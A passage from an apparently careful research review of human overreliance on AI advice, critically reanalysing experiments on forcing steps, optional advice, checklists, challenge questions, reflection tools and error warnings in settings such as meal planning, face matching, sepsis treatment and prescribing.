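The forcing steps cut the overreliance rate by 16 points for the choice of ingredient, but only from 30% to 26% for the whole answer, a drop that could be due to chance. Even with a forcing step, participants who saw a wrong suggestion did much worse than those who had no AI.

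Overall accuracy did not improve on either measure. The averages suggest that losses on questions the AI got right offset most of the gains on questions it got wrong. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, participants must have found the right ingredient on about 72% of the rest when they saw the advice at once and about 67% with a forcing step. These figures are rough because the published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions and a loss of 5 points on the rest almost cancel out, as the break-even rule would predict.

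The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which worked best or whether all three worked.

According to the paper's abstract, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings support a weaker claim. Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and preference were small enough to be due to chance, and the difficulty ratings were nearly identical. Lower trust was correlated with better performance when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But people who distrust an AI will tend to reject more of its mistakes under any design, so this correlation doesn't show that an effective forcing step has to be unpopular.

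### Who benefits

Need for cognition is a personality trait, how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items and split their participants into two groups at the median. They worried that forcing steps would mostly help people who already liked to think hard and widen the gap between the groups.

When the AI was wrong, forcing steps significantly raised the share of fully correct answers among people high in need for cognition, from 2% to 11%. The rise from 3% to 6% among people low in it was not significant. These results are the basis for the claim that forcing steps favour people who enjoy thinking, but they don't establish that the groups differ, because the researchers tested each group separately and significance in only one group doesn't show a difference between them. On the easier part of the task, finding the high-carbohydrate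 ingredient, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts (21 and 17 points).

The group low in need for cognition also overrelied less on the AI when choosing an ingredient, at 50% against 77% when the advice appeared at once. But they weren't better at spotting the AI's errors. They chose some other wrong ingredient far more often (38% against 16%), and both groups found the right one less than 10% of the time.

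Need for cognition may matter more in on-request designs, because the reviewer has to ask for the advice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people low in need for cognition seldom asked for optional advice, while those high in it were more than twice as eager to do so. Someone who rarely asks has little chance to overrely on the AI, but also gets little benefit from it when it is right.

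### What people do when advice is optional

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The recommendations came from a real face-recognition model that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. None of the designs that delayed the advice or made it optional significantly improved overall accuracy compared with showing it immediately.

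In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half the pairs and only on request for the other half. They requested it for 26.5% of the pairs where they had the choice. When the AI was right, they were slightly less accurate in the on-request condition because they missed good advice. When it was wrong, they seemed to do somewhat better in that condition, but there were too few wrong verdicts to confirm the difference.

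People followed the AI more often when they had asked for its recommendation than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. That is a sensible time to ask, but it means the on-request design protects people least when they are most inclined to defer. Because participants chose when to ask, this comparison can't show whether asking itself made them more deferential.

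In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. They asked for the score on 12.0% of pairs when the verdict was right and 19.9% when it was wrong. After asking, they followed the verdict less often, and so rejected more correct verdicts. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask for a verdict when they are undecided, but ask for a score when they already doubt the verdict. The score seems to have done little to reduce those doubts. By contrast, Papenkordt found in a 2024 experiment on classifying objects that requesting an explanation made people rely on the AI more, but those explanations gave reasons, not just a score.

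### Showing advice only when the person disagrees

The third face-matching experiment tested a version of the decide-first design. Its 86 participants recorded a first answer, saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from their answer, and could then change their answer. They also judged some pairs with no AI and others with the verdict visible from the start.

Final accuracy was 93.2% with this design and 92.3% when the verdict was visible from the start, which was not a significant difference. Participants switched to the right answer 59% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted them, and kept their right answer 84% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. They were more confident when rejecting wrong advice than when accepting right advice.

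Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. But by the usual definitions, which count final answers, the overreliance rate in the third experiment rose from about 28% to 38% with delayed advice, and the underreliance rate fell from about 6% to 4%.

The discrepancy comes from participants who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing any advice. The researchers do not count these mistakes as overreliance, because the AI's verdict never appeared. This makes the design look better than it was, because the same mistakes still count as overreliance when the verdict is visible from the start.

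The researchers attribute the worse results on the AI's errors to these shared mistakes, but the mistakes can't fully explain them. When the AI was wrong, 74% of first answers were right. If everyone had kept their first answer, they would have done slightly better than the 72% accuracy of people who saw the wrong verdict from the start. Accuracy fell to 62% because participants gave up right answers once the AI contradicted them. Only nine of the 120 pairs had a wrong verdict, so a few unusual faces could have influenced this result.

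### Forcing steps after the AI has answered

Reviewers often can't produce an independent answer before reading a long AI output. Someone who asks an AI to write a report, for example, doesn't want to write their own for comparison. A forcing step can still come between reading the output and accepting it.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts based on them, for tasks such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready both were for use, completed their group's step, rated them again and wrote feedback. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group considered what would happen if an important step failed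 or changed, and a third group did both exercises. The control group only clicked "Proceed".

The group that identified assumptions had the lowest overreliance rate, and the group that considered a changed step had the highest. Only these two groups differed significantly in overreliance. Neither exercise differed significantly from clicking "Proceed", and doing both gave no clear advantage. The abstract's claim that identifying assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore true only as a ranking of the groups. Participants rated considering a changed step as more helpful than identifying assumptions.

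The results for accuracy are harder to interpret. In the raw figures, the group that identified assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. In a statistical model that adjusts for the task and differences between participants, the same group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45). The model also shows higher accuracy on the plans with errors, while the raw figures show lower accuracy on them. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted inaccurate rather than accurate feedback, but the paper presents the results as accuracy. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that either exercise is better than none.

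### Withholding a single answer

A system can also withhold its preferred answer and offer several options, so that the person has to make the final choice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects physicians from bad advice. The physicians had to decide how much fluid to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure.

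The researchers randomised 228 critical-care physicians in the United States to one of three kinds of advice. Some saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and the rest saw one to three options to avoid. Each physician decided four to six difficult cases, one of them without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

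| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation, the most directive type of advice, did best, even though the AI's recommendations were poor. They did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. But no group did significantly better or worse than physicians who had no advice, so the study doesn't show that the AI helped.

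Physicians often adapted the single recommendation by choosing a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different decision about drugs. They chose such treatments less often than unaided physicians when the advice was good, and apparently more often when it was poor. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider moved towards the listed treatments whether the advice was good or poor. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation is easy to understand and leaves more attention for the patient, while a list takes effort to interpret. Some physicians' comments support this, including a complaint about "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". But this secondary analysis covered six unusually complex cases and may not apply to routine ones.

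### Why the results differ

How much a forcing step can help depends on how much harm the advice does when people see it immediately. One way to estimate that harm is to take the cases where the AI is wrong and compare how often people are right without advice and with immediate advice.

| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Without advice | Advice at once | With the forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
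| Meals, choice of ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals, whole answer | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Faces, advice only on disagreement | 74% | 72% | 62% |

In the meal task, immediate advice lowered people's performance on the choice of ingredient by 41 points, and the forcing steps recovered 19 of them. In the face-matching task, it lowered performance by only about 2 points, so a forcing step could recover very little. People can compare faces at a glance, and they may do so even with the AI's verdict on the screen. Finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate takes more thought, which gives people a reason to let the AI do it.

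Delaying the AI's recommendation is also of little use when a case is too hard for reviewers to judge unaided. On the meal questions where the AI erred, people working without AI got the whole answer right only 18% of the time, so even a forcing step that made everyone ignore the AI would have left most of those answers wrong. In the sepsis cases, unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment less than half the time, so their own judgement would not have been a reliable safeguard either.

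A decide-first design also depends on people committing to their first answer, since someone who knows that the AI's answer is coming can enter a guess and wait. The face-matching participants seem to have taken their first answers seriously, since about 88% of those answers were right. But commitment also makes people reluctant to change their minds, and these participants kept 41% of their wrong first answers when the AI correctly contradicted them. On-request designs don't ask for a first answer. In the experiment on AI-written plans, everyone read the AI's work before giving any rating, so even their first judgement was of the AI's answer.

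Delays also take up reviewers' time, a drawback that experiments with paid volunteers tend to understate. The sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, so a 30-second delay would have made the median decision more than a quarter longer. Over 100 cases, that delay adds 50 minutes. Assume it reduces overreliance by 16 points, as the three forcing designs together did for the choice of ingredient. If the AI is wrong in 25 of the cases, the delay prevents four wrong acceptances, or one for about every 12 minutes of added time. If the AI is wrong in only two, preventing each error takes more than two and a half hours. Reviewers with a queue of cases would probably start using the delay for other work, which would remove much of its benefit.

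Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice in high-risk settings such as passport control and showing it immediately where speed matters more. They also note that when an algorithm is much more accurate than people, rejecting its correct advice becomes the bigger concern. Passport control can be high-risk and also use such an algorithm, so the level of risk alone isn't enough to decide which design to use.

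### Deciding case by case when to withhold advice

A system could use a forcing step only in cases where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Buçinca and colleagues proposed this in 2021, and the later study on adaptive support tested a version of it. Harvard's engineering school reports that the work has since appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*.

Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals and health conditions. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on request. The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people who received these types of help largely at random. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that learns from data which actions lead to the best results, to match the type of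 help to the person's need for cognition, their performance so far, the kind of question and whether the AI was right.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people whose help the system selected to improve accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than people given any other kind of support, including those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. A version meant to improve people's own skills led to more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people low in need for cognition.

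The accuracy result is less impressive than it sounds. Harvard SEAS describes the system as taking account of how confident the AI is, but in the experiments the researchers told the system whether the AI's answer was right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the comparison simple. With only two options, a system told that the recommendation is wrong could simply give the other option. The experiments show that well-timed withholding can improve decisions, but not that a system can time it well using its own estimate of its reliability.

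A simple calculation shows what such a system would need to know. Let q be the chance that the AI is right on a given case with two possible answers, and u the chance that the reviewer would be right unaided. Suppose that reviewers follow 98% of right recommendations and reject 30% of wrong ones, as in the earlier worked example without an aid. Then:

accuracy with advice = 0.98q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.30 + 0.68q

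Withholding the recommendation helps only if this is less than u. The system should withhold its advice when q is below about 59% for a reviewer who would be right 70% of the time alone, and below about 88% for one who would be right 90% of the time. With a single threshold, the system would therefore show the stronger reviewer too much advice or the weaker one too little.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Modiste, a tool that learns what kind of support suits each person. It uses a contextual bandit, a method that adjusts its choices based on the results of earlier ones. Modiste doesn't have to assume that everyone is equally accurate without help, but it needs feedback on whether decisions were right, which can take months or years in medicine or lending.

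Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the reviewer. In a separate analysis of 6,928 patient records, Sivaraman and colleagues found that their system's advantage over the original clinicians shrank significantly in some kinds of complex case. An adaptive system would tend to withhold its advice in those cases, but unaided physicians in the experiment often chose poorly in complex cases too. An adaptive system would also do nothing about the AI's high-confidence errors, because it would show those recommendations as usual.

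## Checklists, verification steps and challenge questions

A forced delay gives reviewers time to check a recommendation, but they still have to work out what to check. Checklists and verification steps list the evidence to consult before accepting a recommendation. Challenge questions instead prompt reviewers to examine their own reasoning.

### When the checklist itself is wrong

One of the earliest experiments on automation bias, reported in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), compared automated and traditional checklists in a flight simulation. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, the automated checklist advised pilots dealing with an engine fire to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, and 75% of them did. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

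These percentages probably describe very few people. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones in a NASA simulator, using 12 aircrews from one airline. The 1992 paper shares two authors with that evaluation and makes the same kind of comparison, so the engine fire may well have happened on the same flights. If it did, and if the crews were divided evenly, each checklist had four crews, and the percentages represent three crews out of four against one out of four. Even if the checklists made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about half the time.

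The researchers' explanation is more useful than the percentages. One electronic version required pilots to acknowledge each completed item, while the other sensed when an item was complete and marked it automatically. Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its display of the aircraft's state instead of reading the instruments. The researchers thought that working through the steps from memory had the same drawback.

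People can also overrely on the checklist itself. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers a form for reviewing an AI's credit recommendations, and software ticks "income verified" using the same database that the AI used. If the database is wrong, the recommendation and the tick will both be wrong, and the tick will seem to confirm the recommendation.

Electronic checklists also have advantages over paper ones. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, a paper from Boeing, argues that they reduce or eliminate several crew errors, such as skipping an item or forgetting the whole list. This is consistent with the cockpit simulation, where the danger came from automating the judgment of whether each item was satisfied. Software can keep track of which items remain without discouraging anyone from looking at the evidence.

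### Four steps in an itemised check

An AI might wrongly recommend that a loan officer refuse an applicant whose income is irregular but large enough to cover the repayments. A checklist will stop this error only if it includes an item about irregular income, the officer opens the bank statements, she reads them correctly and records what they show, and her answer changes the decision.

The probabilities multiply:

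share of errors stopped = i × e × r × d

Here i is the share of errors for which the list has a relevant item, and e, r and d are the chances that the reviewer consults the evidence, records it correctly and acts on it, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. If all four are 80%, the checklist stops about 41% of the errors that the reviewer would otherwise have missed. Adding a relevant item for every error, with nothing else changed, would raise this to only 51%.

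The numbers are invented, but research in aviation, medicine and education gives some idea of how each step fails in practice.

### Missing items

In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) watched crews on 60 flights by three airlines and recorded 899 deviations from procedure, 194 of them in checklist use. At all three airlines, pilots first set the controls from memory, moving across the panels in a fixed pattern, and then confirmed the important settings with a checklist.

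In 48 cases, one or both pilots skipped some or all of the first stage and did the work while reading the checklist. Any skipped steps that weren't on the checklist were never done. The checklist's designers had not meant it to cover everything, but the pilots used it as if it did. Reviewers of AI recommendations could easily treat a list of the system's known faults the same way and stop looking for others once they reach the end. The list will also go out of date if a new version of the AI makes different mistakes.

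A checklist can include an item but word it poorly. One checklist had a single hydraulics entry, with the reply "Set and checked", for both the pump switches overhead and the pressure gauges on the forward panel. Some pilots looked only at the switches before giving the full reply, and Berman and Dismukes suspect many of them never realised they had skipped the gauges. Separate entries would have made the omission easier to notice.

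### Ticking without looking

The observers also recorded 43 replies that pilots gave without an effective visual check. On one flight, the first officer asked about the doors and the captain answered "Closed" while looking down at his flight bag. The panel showed that the aft cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake.

Telling people to verify does not reliably prevent overreliance. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for nine patients, each of whom had one medicine on their list that was clearly unsafe for them. The researchers told the students that the system's alerts were occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with a standard drug reference and believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert. Students could open the reference from the alert itself.

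| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

In the last column, the system failed to flag the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. Students missed about half of the unsafe medicines even with no alerts, so much of the problem was that they didn't know enough or didn't look carefully. But that share rose by almost 29 percentage points when the system failed to flag the unsafe medicine, and a false alarm led students to leave out the safe medicine in nearly two thirds of cases. Every student received an instruction to double-check, so the experiment can't show how many errors the instruction prevented, but many clearly remained.

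Longer medication lists and interruptions made no significant difference to these errors. That is a little surprising if the effort of checking caused them, although even the longest lists had only eight medicines.

The flight-simulator experiment with 80 students, described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, had a similar result. The students with an automated aid knew that it was fallible and that their gauges and map were always accurate. Everything was on one screen. When the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, they followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never did. They estimated that its directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that the aid was nearly perfect does not explain why they followed it.

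Both groups of students knew they should check and had the means to. A checklist adds a visible requirement at the moment of decision, which may help, but people can tick a box without looking. Berman and Dismukes recommend pointing at each control while giving the reply, a technique they saw one pilot use. It draws both pilots' attention to the item and slows them down slightly. A form for reviewing AI output could ask for something comparable, such as the figure on the bank statement instead of "checked". A reviewer can still invent a figure, but that is harder to do by accident than ticking a box without looking.

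Reviewers can honestly misreport what they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions after a simulated flight were prone to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An organisation that audits completed forms may therefore be reading what reviewers assumed was there. In the same study, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

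### Looking without seeing

People can look directly at the evidence and still report what they expected. Berman and Dismukes observed a captain who looked at the switch for an air supply and said it was on when it was off. Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors experiments in which some participants followed a wrong automated cue even though they had consulted all the information needed to reject it.

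Repeating a check helps less than one might expect, because the second check tends to miss what the first one missed. On one flight, a first officer forgot to switch the pressurisation system to its flight setting. The crew then ran two checklists that included the relevant panel and missed the error both times. Berman and Dismukes point out that many people find it hard to check something carefully twice within a few minutes.

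Reviewers sometimes see the evidence but don't know enough to judge it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score educational videos on ten qualities, including factual accuracy. A video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the background to judge it. An AI system caught the mistake. A checklist item such as "Is this accurate?" is of little use without a reference to check against.

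### Noticing without acting

A reviewer who finds a problem still has to reject the recommendation, and may have reasons not to. This last step is easy to overlook because it comes after the checking is finished.

Rank is one reason a pilot may not challenge a colleague's error. In the flights that Berman and Dismukes observed, captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, whereas first officers caught 12.1% of those that captains made. The observers couldn't tell whether the silent pilots had missed a deviation or had seen it and said nothing, but a difference in attention probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

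Procedures can also discourage disagreement with a system. Jovchevski and colleagues note that reviewers who must write a long justification for departing from a system's output, but none for following it, will treat the output as the standard their own judgement has to beat. They cite work by Pozzi on NarxCare, an American system that guides the prescribing of controlled drugs. Doctors who depart from its recommendations risk being labelled "overprescribers" and, in the worst case, losing their licence. Even if a checklist helps these doctors recognise a wrong recommendation, it does not remove the risk of being penalised for rejecting it.

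The same paper also describes how American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three airmen. Investigators found that the crews had acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

The teaching-video experiment seems to measure this failure directly. The 12 experts scored 12 videos without AI. In a second round they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told them to verify and not to copy, but didn't mention that some of the AI's scores contained planted errors of at least two points. Average agreement was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. Yet the experts revised 21% of the 312 ratings affected by a planted error, hardly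 more than the 17% they revised when the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

But the experts made these ratings themselves before seeing the AI's output, so leaving them unchanged when the AI is wrong is usually right. Very few planted errors did any damage. Of the ratings that experts revised after seeing a planted error, 17% moved towards it, or about 11 of the 312.

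Inaction is a more plausible problem where the AI was right. On the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell only from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment. Some experts must have agreed with the AI but kept their own, different score, which is underreliance. Part of this small gain may also be due to practice, because no group rated the videos twice without AI.

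The default protected these experts, because their own score stood if they did nothing. In many workplaces the AI's answer goes through unless somebody changes it, and under that default the same experts would have been a much weaker safeguard. They expressed clear disagreement, a rating of 1 or 2, with only 44% of the planted errors, so at least 56% would have passed. Errors of four points were easier to catch than errors of two, but the experts still objected to only 55% of the larger errors.

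A stricter rule, under which any clear disagreement blocks the AI's score, would ensure that noticing an error led to action. It would also block the 10% of correct scores with which experts clearly disagreed. By the break-even rule, this policy improves accuracy over accepting every score only if the AI is right less than about 81% of the time (0.44 / 0.54). This assumes that both kinds of error are equally serious, that blocking a wrong score leads to a right one, and that blocking a right score leads to a wrong one.

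### A checklist for diagnosis, without AI

Medical researchers have tested checklists as a remedy for doctors' own errors of reasoning. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of a short checklist called SLOW. The trial involved no AI, so participants had only their own first impressions to resist.

The name is a reminder to slow down, and each letter stands for a prompt:

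- S asks whether the doctor is sure, to counter overconfidence.
- L asks them to look again at the data, consider what is lacking and see how the facts link together.
- O asks them to consider the opposite of their conclusion, to counter anchoring.
- W asks for the worst-case scenario, to stop them ending the search at the first thing they find.

Participants worked through ten written cases online, each meant to provoke a particular bias. After each case, the SLOW group had to go through the on-screen prompts before continuing. They averaged 2.8 correct cases, against 3.1 in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 fewer cases to 0.45 more, and SLOW made no significant difference on any individual case.

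The trial has serious weaknesses. The researchers wanted usable answers from 168 people but got them from only 76. About 300 had started, and many quit after a case or two. Some cases were also too hard for a checklist to help much, including one that all but one participant got wrong. Still, the upper end of the confidence interval is less than half a case in ten, so a large benefit among the people who finished is unlikely.

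SLOW may have failed because people didn't engage with it. The group with the prompts took 113 seconds longer over all ten cases, a difference that could be due to chance. That is about 11 seconds per case for four prompts that each call for some thought. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants clicked through the prompts without thinking about them.

They also interviewed 20 medical students and doctors, who talked through the same cases aloud, and these results looked much better. Without SLOW, people tended to settle on a description of the problem at once. In a case about a hidden infection, for example, one participant decided early on that the patient was seeking drugs, and anyone who made that mistake interpreted the rest of the case accordingly. SLOW helped many people reconsider. Those who had made errors often added precautions to their plans after considering the opposite,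 so the patient would have been safer even though the diagnosis was no more accurate.

The trial scored only whether answers were right, so it would have missed such a benefit. But the interviews are weak evidence that the tool works. Assignment wasn't random, since the first five people had no tool and the next 15 did. An interviewer also listened to everyone and would have noticed if they skipped a prompt. Thinking aloud may itself make people reason more carefully. The participants liked SLOW and felt that it helped them, which is another reason not to judge an aid by its users' opinions.

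O'Sullivan and Schofield cite a review in which most interventions against cognitive bias were at least partly successful, but only 13 of its studies involved health professionals, and their quality varied widely.

### Plain checklists and wrong AI advice

None of the experiments above compares people reviewing the same fallible AI with and without a checklist, although an organisation considering a checklist for its reviewers needs that comparison. In the cockpit simulation, the checklist was the source of the wrong advice. The prescribing students all received the same instruction to verify. The SLOW trial did not involve AI. This is the central gap in the evidence, and without a randomised comparison, the claim that a plain checklist reduces overreliance on AI rests on analogy.

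Skitka's research group came closest to testing a checklist for AI recommendations, but used a simulated flight aid rather than a modern AI system. Their second study compared two-person crews with people working alone. It also varied the training participants received and whether they saw a prompt to verify the aid's directives, which is roughly a one-item checklist. In their published abstract, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick credit the improvement to training about automation bias and the errors it causes, which reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Crews were as likely as individuals to make both kinds of error.

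Training may have helped with only one kind of error because people who have learned to distrust directives are prompted to check when one appears. When the aid gives none, they have to remember to check without a cue, and a checklist that applies to every case might help them more than training did. This hypothesis is reasonable, and the prescribing experiment shows how large the gain could be, but it needs a trial.

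The analogy is strongest when the reviewer can test the AI's recommendation against readily available evidence, as in the prescribing task, where one page of a drug reference would have shown whether the recommendation was correct. It is weaker when the evidence is ambiguous, because a reviewer who completes every item honestly may still reach the AI's conclusion.

### Challenge questions

A verification step checks whether a particular fact is true. A challenge question is more open and might ask for the strongest reason to reject the recommendation, a finding that the recommendation doesn't explain, or another diagnosis that fits the same symptoms. The "opposite" prompt in SLOW is a challenge question.

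A challenge question makes the reviewer search for evidence that an AI's explanation leaves out. The explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer, and a reader who finds them plausible has little cause to search further. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which explanations did not consistently reduce people's acceptance of wrong suggestions and sometimes increased it.

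Almost any recommendation is open to some objection, so a reviewer who is good at finding objections will find them for right recommendations too. A challenge question that asks for objections helps reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones only if the objections to wrong ones are noticeably stronger and the reviewer can see that they are. Otherwise it makes people more reluctant to accept any recommendation. Asking reviewers to weigh the best objection against the evidence in favour might reduce this risk, although such a question takes longer to answer and is easier to answer badly.

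Experiments with AI have so far produced little evidence that challenge questions reduce overreliance. In the study of AI-written plans, asking people to look for a hidden assumption or to imagine a step failing did not clearly reduce it. The trial of Pakistani physicians can't show whether listing the findings against each diagnosis helped.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

People soon learn to answer a fixed question without thinking. A Reflection Machine is meant to avoid this by fitting its questions to the case. In the medical version that Haselager and colleagues described in 2024, the software might point out inconsistent data or an unusual feature of the patient, or ask the doctor to consider a less likely but clinically important diagnosis. It doesn't propose an answer, and the doctor has to respond before acting on the original recommendation.

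The doctor may also come to overrely on the Reflection Machine. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this risk is smaller because the software asks questions and doesn't state facts. A question only needs to be relevant, so it can't mislead anyone the way a wrong diagnosis can. They add that developers have become better at keeping language models within a narrow conversational role.

This reply deals with errors of commission better than errors of omission. A doctor who has just answered three well-chosen questions about a patient may assume that no others were worth asking. If the software missed the most important inconsistency, the doctor could be reassured by the lack of a question about it, just as the prescribing students were reassured when the alert system gave no alert. The risk is greatest when the Reflection Machine and the diagnostic system were trained on the same data, since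 they will probably miss the same problems.

Reflection also takes time. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a Reflection Machine is no use when a decision has to be made in seconds, and suggest using it earlier. In military operations, for instance, people could examine the assumptions behind a mission while planning it, when they still have the time and authority to change it. Most office and hospital decisions allow more time, but a doctor with 40 patients to see will not want a conversation about each one.

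Defeaters are built-in signals that an output may be flawed. The term comes from the theory of knowledge, where a defeater is a reason that removes or outweighs the support for a belief. Defeaters are more selective than a Reflection Machine, which can question any recommendation, even a sound one. They appear only when the system has a specific reason to doubt the output, and they require the reviewer to look at other evidence before deciding.

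For the loan applicant with an irregular income, an undercutting defeater would give the officer a reason to discount the score, for example that the scoring model was trained on very few people with this pattern of earnings. A rebutting defeater would give her a reason to think the applicant would repay the loan, for example that he has made every rent payment for three years. A checklist item about irregular income could lead her to the same evidence, but only if she opened the file and recognised what the evidence meant.

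Reflection Machines and defeaters are still only proposed remedies for automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues favour them partly because they want reviewers to take responsibility for their decisions as well as make fewer mistakes. They cite recent work by Wingerter and colleagues suggesting that reflection could strengthen users' critical abilities, but no trial in which either tool reduced the number of wrong recommendations that people accepted. Unlike checklists and challenge questions, defeaters also require a system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

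## Warnings and signals about AI error

A general warning states that the AI makes mistakes, or how often it does, and is the same for every recommendation. It requires less of a system than a defeater does. A case-specific signal, such as a confidence score or a red light beside a doubtful diagnosis, varies between recommendations.

Only a case-specific signal can show reviewers which cases to check most carefully. Suppose 10 of an AI's 100 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 20 properly. A warning that 10% are wrong gives her no reason to check one recommendation over another, and checking 20 at random will find about two errors. If a signal marks 20 recommendations as doubtful and seven of them are wrong, checking those 20 will find seven errors.

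In signal detection terms, a general warning mainly shifts the criterion, because it makes people more reluctant to accept any recommendation. It can improve discrimination only indirectly, by prompting people to look harder at evidence they already have. Some warnings fall between general and case-specific. For example, a notice that software often misjudges lung nodules with spiky edges is the same for every scan, but a radiologist can use it to identify which scans to worry about.

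### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested general warnings in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, based on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI's classification appeared above the picture. The AI misclassified ten of these samples, all with the same fairly even mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

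In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, half of 198 online participants read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had AI support. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

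| Experiment and group | First 60 samples (AI on) | Last 25 samples (AI off) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

According to Vicente and Matute's abstract, stressing the risk of error worked better than stressing accuracy. The evidence is thin, because the difference between the groups given these two messages could easily be due to chance. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than people given no accuracy figure, and only in the second half of the assisted samples. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song in which either wording made people less likely to accept an AI's advice, with no difference between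 the two.

People who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed more of its wrong advice than the other two groups did. Yet when asked afterwards, they estimated its error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate. Knowing roughly how often a system errs doesn't seem to be enough to make people catch its errors.

The warning in the second experiment cut overreliance by about 12 points without making people noticeably worse on samples the AI got right, so it would be a very good aid by the break-even rule. But participants could see the answer themselves with a little care, so they could safely reject a recommendation that looked wrong. A general warning would probably do less good, and more harm, where reviewers can't easily judge the case without the AI.

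In the third experiment, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Wrong advice raised the error rate from 4% to 35%, and the warning lowered it by only three points. When the second and third experiments are pooled, the error rate is about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. The warning probably helps a little, but much less than the second experiment alone suggests.

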